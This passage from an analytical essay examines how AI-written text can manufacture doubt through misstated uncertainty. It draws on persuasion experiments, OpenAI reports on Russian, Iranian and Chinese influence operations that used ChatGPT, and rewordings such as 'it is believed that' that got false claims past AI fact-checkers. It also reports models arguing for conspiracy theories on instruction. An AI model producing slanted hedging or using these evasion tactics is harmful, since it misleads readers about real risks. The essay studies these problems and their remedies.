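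The training probably would not prevent exaggerated doubt, and it might even encourage some. The original request asked for extreme and assertive articles, so the model learned to avoid a loud style of persuasion. The tarvene leaflet that calls for more research is calm and impersonal, and would look much more like the neutral articles. Llama also wrote more than half of those neutral articles, and was instructed to present all viewpoints evenly. On a question where the evidence strongly favours one side, a model that follows this instruction produces false balance. Jose and colleagues did not test for false balance, and the table's count of techniques does not include doubt.

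### Testing the wording alone

None of these experiments changed only the stated uncertainty in an AI-written text. Google DeepMind's researchers and Costello and colleagues changed a model's instructions, which altered its facts, tone and arguments together. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for hedges after the experiment. The studies therefore show that models can mislead people, but not how much of the effect comes from wording that makes a claim sound less certain than it is.

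Researchers could test this directly by having a model summarise the tarvene studies in four versions. Two would state that tarvene causes asthma, and two that it may cause asthma. One of each pair would also mention that ten of the eleven studies found the effect. Readers randomly assigned to a version would then rate how likely it is that tarvene causes asthma. The difference in ratings between "causes" and "may cause" would show the effect of the hedge, and comparing that difference with and without the count of studies would show whether the count protects readers from it. Koehler's results suggest that the count would help, though perhaps not completely.

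Testing whether the doubt lasts would be much harder. Suppose readers' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the hedge lowers credence by 10 points. With about 100 readers per version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 14% of it remained after ten months, as with the AI's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the difference would be 1.4 points, and researchers would need about 5,000 readers per version for the same chance.

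## Whether use at scale makes the problem worse, and what counters it

A lasting effect of one or two points would hardly matter for a single reader, but it could matter if the same text or the same model reached millions. The argument that AI will make the problem worse has four premises:

1. Language models make it cheap to write persuasive text for particular audiences.
2. A single model's habits of hedging reach a very large number of readers.
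3. Misstated uncertainty gets past fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time.
4. Doubt is easier to create than to remove.

Making text easier to produce mainly helps people who run deliberate campaigns. But a popular assistant could mislead many users even if nobody intends it to, because it could have a slant its developer has never noticed.

### Cheap text and covert campaigns

A documented case can show that a model is able to produce misleading text (capability), that someone has used it for that purpose (use), or that the text changed what people believed or did (effect). Reports about AI and propaganda often do not distinguish between these.

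In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate 2,000 false claims about 20 recent events. Some of the prompts included information about persuasion strategies common in misinformation. On a believability scale from 1 to 7, language models simulating American readers gave claims written without this information 2.68, and claims written with it up to 2.94. The model could therefore produce plausible falsehoods in bulk, but they were less believable than fact-checked claims that had circulated about the same events, which scored 3.13. Because the readers were simulated, these ratings are weak evidence of how people would respond.

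The main evidence of use comes from developers' threat reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to operators in China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and wrote comments about data centres raising household electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted these comments with links to genuine news stories. The other group asked ChatGPT for large batches of short, colloquial comments on tariffs, technology and other subjects, often specifying the number.

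Most of these posts attracted little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. This is evidence of use without effect, and a poor example of the tactic, because the cost of data centres to households is a legitimate public question. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees their critics.

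Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an operation built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The site featured a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Typical posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

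The clearest sign of an effect comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the centre's local employees interviewed regional experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who they were working for. OpenAI put the operation in the second-highest category, which none of its earlier cases had reached, because there was evidence that it had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

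A politician's comment shows that a story has spread, but not that it has changed anyone's beliefs or that it spread because of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by its employees. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as creating fake leaked documents. They also asked it to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

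The same investigation uncovered an Iranian operation that got further by relying on the credibility of established outlets than by posting in bulk. The operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict, then pitched them to real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also produced batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little evidence that many people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

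AI has also been used to dispute a well-supported scientific finding, which the covert operations did not do. In March 2025, the journal *Science of Climate Change* published a paper that disputes human-caused warming and lists Grok 3, a model made by xAI, as its lead author. Its human co-authors include Willie Soon, a long-standing critic of mainstream climate science. Listing a model as the author may make the paper look impartial, but people who already held its conclusion chose the question and worked with the model on the text.

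These cases partly support the objection that people who wanted to spread doubt already had ample means. The tobacco companies ran a national campaign in 1954 without computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. AI probably makes more difference to people with little money. A small varnish maker could not have paid for a campaign on the scale of the tobacco industry's, but with AI it could now write separate leaflets about tarvene for painters, parents and safety inspectors in an afternoon.

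More text may not be much more persuasive, however. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford points out that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found only a small benefit from tailoring messages to individuals, and that anyone a model pushes in one direction is likely to meet arguments for the other side. This is more reassuring about elections, where both sides campaign hard, than about a solvent, where few people have a reason to campaign for the accurate view. In the model of selective sharing, the propagandist succeeded because policymakers heard from him far more than from the scientists.

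A campaign might also target people who are already suspicious. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) argues that people in wealthy democracies express fairly high trust in research overall, but that adversaries can exploit pockets of distrust. Tailored text that is easy to produce would suit that purpose, although the paper proposes a framework for studying the problem and does not measure how often it happens.

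Threat reports probably miss the less obvious uses of AI, because investigators look for signs such as disguised locations and fake identities. A trade association that openly asked ChatGPT for a cautious leaflet about tarvene would show none of these signs, so such requests could be common without appearing in any report.

### A slant in a widely used assistant

If many people rely on the same assistant, its mistakes do not cancel out as those of separate writers might. Suppose a thousand journalists each estimate how likely it is that tarvene causes asthma, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of their estimates would typically be off by about 0.6 points (20 divided by the square root of 1,000). If they all instead repeat an assistant's estimate that is 5 points too low, their average is also 5 points too low, however many journalists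 there are.

Even a 5-point drop in credence can change decisions. Suppose a million varnishers consult the assistant. With accurate information, 2% of them would be above the credence at which they would buy a mask, but by less than 5 points. The slant would lead those 20,000 people to go without one.

These figures assume a consistent slant, but there is some evidence against that on climate change. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models retreat from the scientific consensus when prompts are sceptical of it, by measuring how often their answers asserted the consensus, hedged, or used wording that suggests false balance. As the prompts became more sceptical, a Llama model asserted the consensus more often, while its rates of hedging and false balance stayed flat.

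That is the opposite of the retreat the researchers had predicted, but it comes from one model on one subject. Developers also have more reason to check a model's answers about climate change than about an obscure solvent. Counting phrases shows whether hedging increased, but not whether the original amount suited the evidence. A model that hedged too much in reply to neutral prompts could keep hedging at the same rate and still appear robust.

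Earlier results also suggest that an assistant could be fair about vaccines but slanted about pesticides, or that its slant could change with its next version. Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges can mean different things on different tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 behaved in nearly opposite ways when researchers asked them to promote conspiracy theories. A developer would have to repeat something like the paired test on many subjects to detect such differences.

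The same reach makes a slant easier to correct. A developer can correct a model once and improve the answers all its users receive, whereas correcting a bad habit among a thousand journalists means persuading each of them to change.

### How AI fact-checkers handle uncertain wording

Fact-checkers commonly take a single claim and label it true or false. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this when a false claim sounds uncertain. The researchers started with 211 false statements about climate change and kept the ones that each model correctly called false, which left 181 for GPT-4o mini, 136 for Llama 3 and 110 for DeepSeek-V2. They then reworded each statement in six ways, for example by adding "may", turning it into a question, or opening with a phrase such as "it is believed that".

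The models still called most of the reworded statements false, but 24 to 28% escaped the label, depending on the model. Phrases about belief were the most effective. By the researchers' counts, 44 to 50% of the statements that contained them escaped the label. GPT-4o mini let through only 16% of the questions.

Some of these changes were reasonable. "Some people believe the Earth is flat" is true, even though the Earth is round. Van de Sande and colleagues take no position on which label is correct, and they warn that flagging every uncertain version of a falsehood could stop people from discussing it. They also counted any reply other than "false" as a change, even if the model had only repeated the question. All three models are now old, and the researchers used small versions.

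The researchers also asked each model to rate how often people make statements of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 100. Statements that a model rated as more common were more likely to go unlabelled, and for GPT-4o mini an extra ten points roughly doubled the odds of this. The ratings are the models' guesses, not counts of real statements, so they do not show that a campaign could get a claim past a checker by repeating it. But a checker that is more lenient with familiar phrases would be poorly suited to finding the claims a campaign repeats most.

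Van de Sande and colleagues tested only false claims, so their experiment covers only one side of the tactic. A false claim introduced by "it is believed that" resembles the mould leaflet, because both promote a rival to the well-supported explanation. The leaflet that calls for more research instead hedges a true claim. A checker that could answer only "true" or "false" would have to accept "tarvene may play a part in asthma", since the sentence is literally true.

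A better checker would compare the whole text with the evidence. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, built a system that does this for responses to prompts that contain the relevant facts. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the facts into single pieces of information and gives each a weight of 1, 2 (helpful context) or 3 (decisive).
2. A second AI agent compares each fact with the response and gives it four scores from 0 to 1, for leaving the fact out, distorting it, changing the subject, and obscuring it with vague wording such as hedges.
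3. The system averages the four scores for each fact, then calculates a weighted average across all the facts.

Suppose there are three facts about tarvene: ten of eleven studies found the effect (weight 3), new cases fell where workshops stopped using the solvent (weight 3), and the mechanism is unknown (weight 1). The leaflet that calls for more research might score 0.66 for omission and 1 for vagueness on the studies, which averages 0.415 over the four scores. It leaves out the fall in cases completely, so it scores 1 for omission on that fact, an average of 0.25. It reports the unknown mechanism fairly and scores 0. The final index is (3 × 0.415 + 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0) / 7, or about 0.29.

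That figure is low for such a misleading leaflet because the index averages four scores for each fact, so completely omitting a decisive fact gets only a quarter of the maximum score. Cai and colleagues also tried using the highest of the four scores instead, which would raise the leaflet's index to 0.86.

Cai and colleagues report that DECOR detected deception better than five other methods that need no access to a model's internals, including asking another model whether a response is deceptive. They tested it on 600 responses, each labelled by two experts, and on 47 longer conversations. Many of the scenarios gave the model a reason to mislead. In one, a healthcare agent had an incentive to play down side effects.

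DECOR's main limitation is that somebody has to supply the facts. The prompts in these tests already contained them, but a chatbot that answers a question about tarvene from its training has no list of facts to check against. A person would first have to write a sound summary of the eleven studies, and could introduce a slant of their own. Even so, the method shows that misstated uncertainty can be detected. Systems that label claims one at a time miss it, as did the propaganda classifiers of Jose and colleagues, who left doubt out of their main analysis.

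### Whether doubt is harder to remove than to create

Experiments with conspiracy theories give little support to the idea that doubt is generally easier to create than to remove. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no inherent advantage for either promoting or debunking a theory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of their paper, suggests that debunking may have the advantage where bots on both sides compete, because it does more to change what people post.

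Removing a false belief does seem to require evidence. For *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a GPT-4 model argue against it. Average belief fell by 10.9 points, from about 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell about as much when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds, when the exchange was a debate, and when the model was told to inform people instead of persuading them. When the model had to persuade them without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

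Shorter replies also worked about as well as long ones. Cutting them from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation reduced the number of factual claims by about a third. This counts against the idea that persuasion simply grows with volume, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that groups of persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. The comparisons in *Just the Facts* could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so length may still have a modest effect.

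In a second study with GPT-5.2, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message lowered it by 11.8. Belief fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the model about something unrelated. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the single message kept 79% of the conversation's effect. A model can write such a message as easily as it can write a misleading leaflet, but the message will usually be much longer than the text it answers. Even the shorter conversations ran to hundreds of words, while "not all studies agree" is four words long.

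Models may have little evidence to offer soon after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Debunking conversations lowered people's belief in their own theory about the event by about 7 points, compared with conversations about other topics. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and emphasising what was still unknown. This honest hedging is useful because it answers an overconfident theory with an accurate account of how little anyone knows.

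However, weakening belief in a conspiracy theory did not always restore trust in the official account. In the Trump experiment, the conversations had no clear effect on that trust, perhaps because hardly any official explanation existed yet. In the Kirk experiment, they raised it by about 5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, but were not clearly better than a plain list of the known facts. A varnisher who gave up the mould theory could still be unsure about tarvene.

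The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had taken part in a debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such benefit when they asked about an attack on a church in Michigan, though average belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower.

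Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that ratings taken just before and after a conversation miss much of what happens in it. They read transcripts from an earlier debunking study and found that resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources. Wardle and colleagues also worry that debunking could strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it. The results in *Just the Facts* are more encouraging. Even the most convinced fifth of participants became less confident on average, though some people may have become more confident.

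Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable, which would limit the damage that misleading models can do at scale. But readers first have to notice that a model is unreliable, which is hard when it says nothing false. A general loss of trust would also make accurate models somewhat less useful. When Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments, they found that the effect of debunking was about 2 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with relatively low trust still became about 11 points less confident in their conspiracy theory.

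### Remedies and belief in true claims

A remedy that makes people doubt everything would help a writer who wants to make strong evidence look weak. Guo and colleagues therefore compare remedies by what happens to belief in true content as well as false:

| Remedy | Effect on belief in true content |
|---|---|
| Fact-checks and labels | More scepticism in one evaluation |
| Tips on media literacy | More scepticism in one evaluation |
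| Games and videos about manipulation techniques | Mixed results |
| Reminder to consider accuracy | No change in people, slightly lower in two language models |
| Guo and colleagues' briefing | No change in people, higher in two language models |

Most of these results come from separate studies, so the table can't show which remedy is best. Guo and colleagues directly compared only their briefing and the accuracy reminder.

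Their briefing teaches people how misinformation persuades. The researchers used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. The briefing explains how common each group is and which ones tend to appear together, and notes that using a persuasion strategy does not make a claim false.

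To test the briefing, the researchers randomly assigned 749 Americans to read it, one of three alternatives, or nothing. Each person then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average gap between the ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider for people who read the briefing than for those who read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On subjects participants called unfamiliar, the gap was 0.42 points wider, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80. Participants reported their familiarity with each subject after the briefing, which may have affected their answers.

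Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people more cynical. The reminder may be important for preventing cynicism. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a simulated reader. When they taught it the strategies without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower.

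The briefing would probably be a weak defence against misstated uncertainty. The strategies that cluster most strongly in the playbook include conspiracy theories, fear and fabrication, and the leaflet that calls for more research uses none of them. The experiment showed that the briefing creates no extra doubt about true claims, but it did not test whether the briefing protects a true belief from a misleading text. About a third of the claims in the collection manipulated information in some way, and a briefing that concentrated on those might be more useful.

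Weight-of-evidence statements, such as "ten of eleven studies found the effect", address the problem more directly because they show readers which position most of the evidence or most experts support. The experiments on false balance suggest that these statements help but don't fully solve the problem.

Unlike a general warning about misinformation, a weight-of-evidence statement also gives readers no reason to doubt a well-supported claim. But it can mislead them when a minority view turns out to be right. In 1984 a writer could accurately have said that most doctors did not blame bacteria for stomach ulcers, and this would have made readers less likely to believe something true. Describing the evidence as well as how many experts agree is safer, because readers can then judge the majority's reasons.

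The effect of AI debunking on true beliefs is less clear. Participants in *Just the Facts* rated only the conspiracy theory they had named, so the study can't show whether the conversations also made them doubt anything true. The increase in trust after the Kirk conversations is mildly reassuring. The greater danger is that someone uses a model to cast doubt on something true, since a model that can argue against a conspiracy theory can also argue against the tarvene studies. The accuracy instruction in the earlier conspiracy experiments reduced this danger but did not remove it.

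### Developers' rules and the EU AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has, and not to create false impressions through selective emphasis, misleading implications or technically true statements. A Claude model that answered a varnisher's question with the paragraph about mixed studies would break the rule about false impressions, even if every sentence was accurate.

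The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec include much of the same guidance. Under them, models should express uncertainty where appropriate, give due weight to the best-supported information, and not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. OpenAI gives more direct guidance than Anthropic on false balance but is less explicit about misleading emphasis.

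Both companies' honesty rules mainly cover what a model tells its own user. Anthropic does not treat a persuasive essay as dishonest if the user asked for one, because the user knows that the essay does not give the model's own view. A varnish maker could therefore request a one-sided leaflet without being deceived, but customers who read it would not know how it was produced. Separate rules against misuse may cover some of these requests. By October 2026 Anthropic had tightened its rules on elections, surveillance and other kinds of abuse, according to a headline in Business Today.

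A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually argued for conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary rules, but only in a narrow set of cases. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation.

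A varnish seller that told its chatbot to play down the evidence about tarvene might break Article 5 if customers stopped wearing masks and were likely to develop asthma as a result. The article does not cover doubt that changes only what people believe. It also fits poorly with an assistant that hedges too much out of habit, because the technique must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The ban protects groups as well as individuals, but a regulator would still have to prove that a shift of a few points in people's confidence had changed their decisions.
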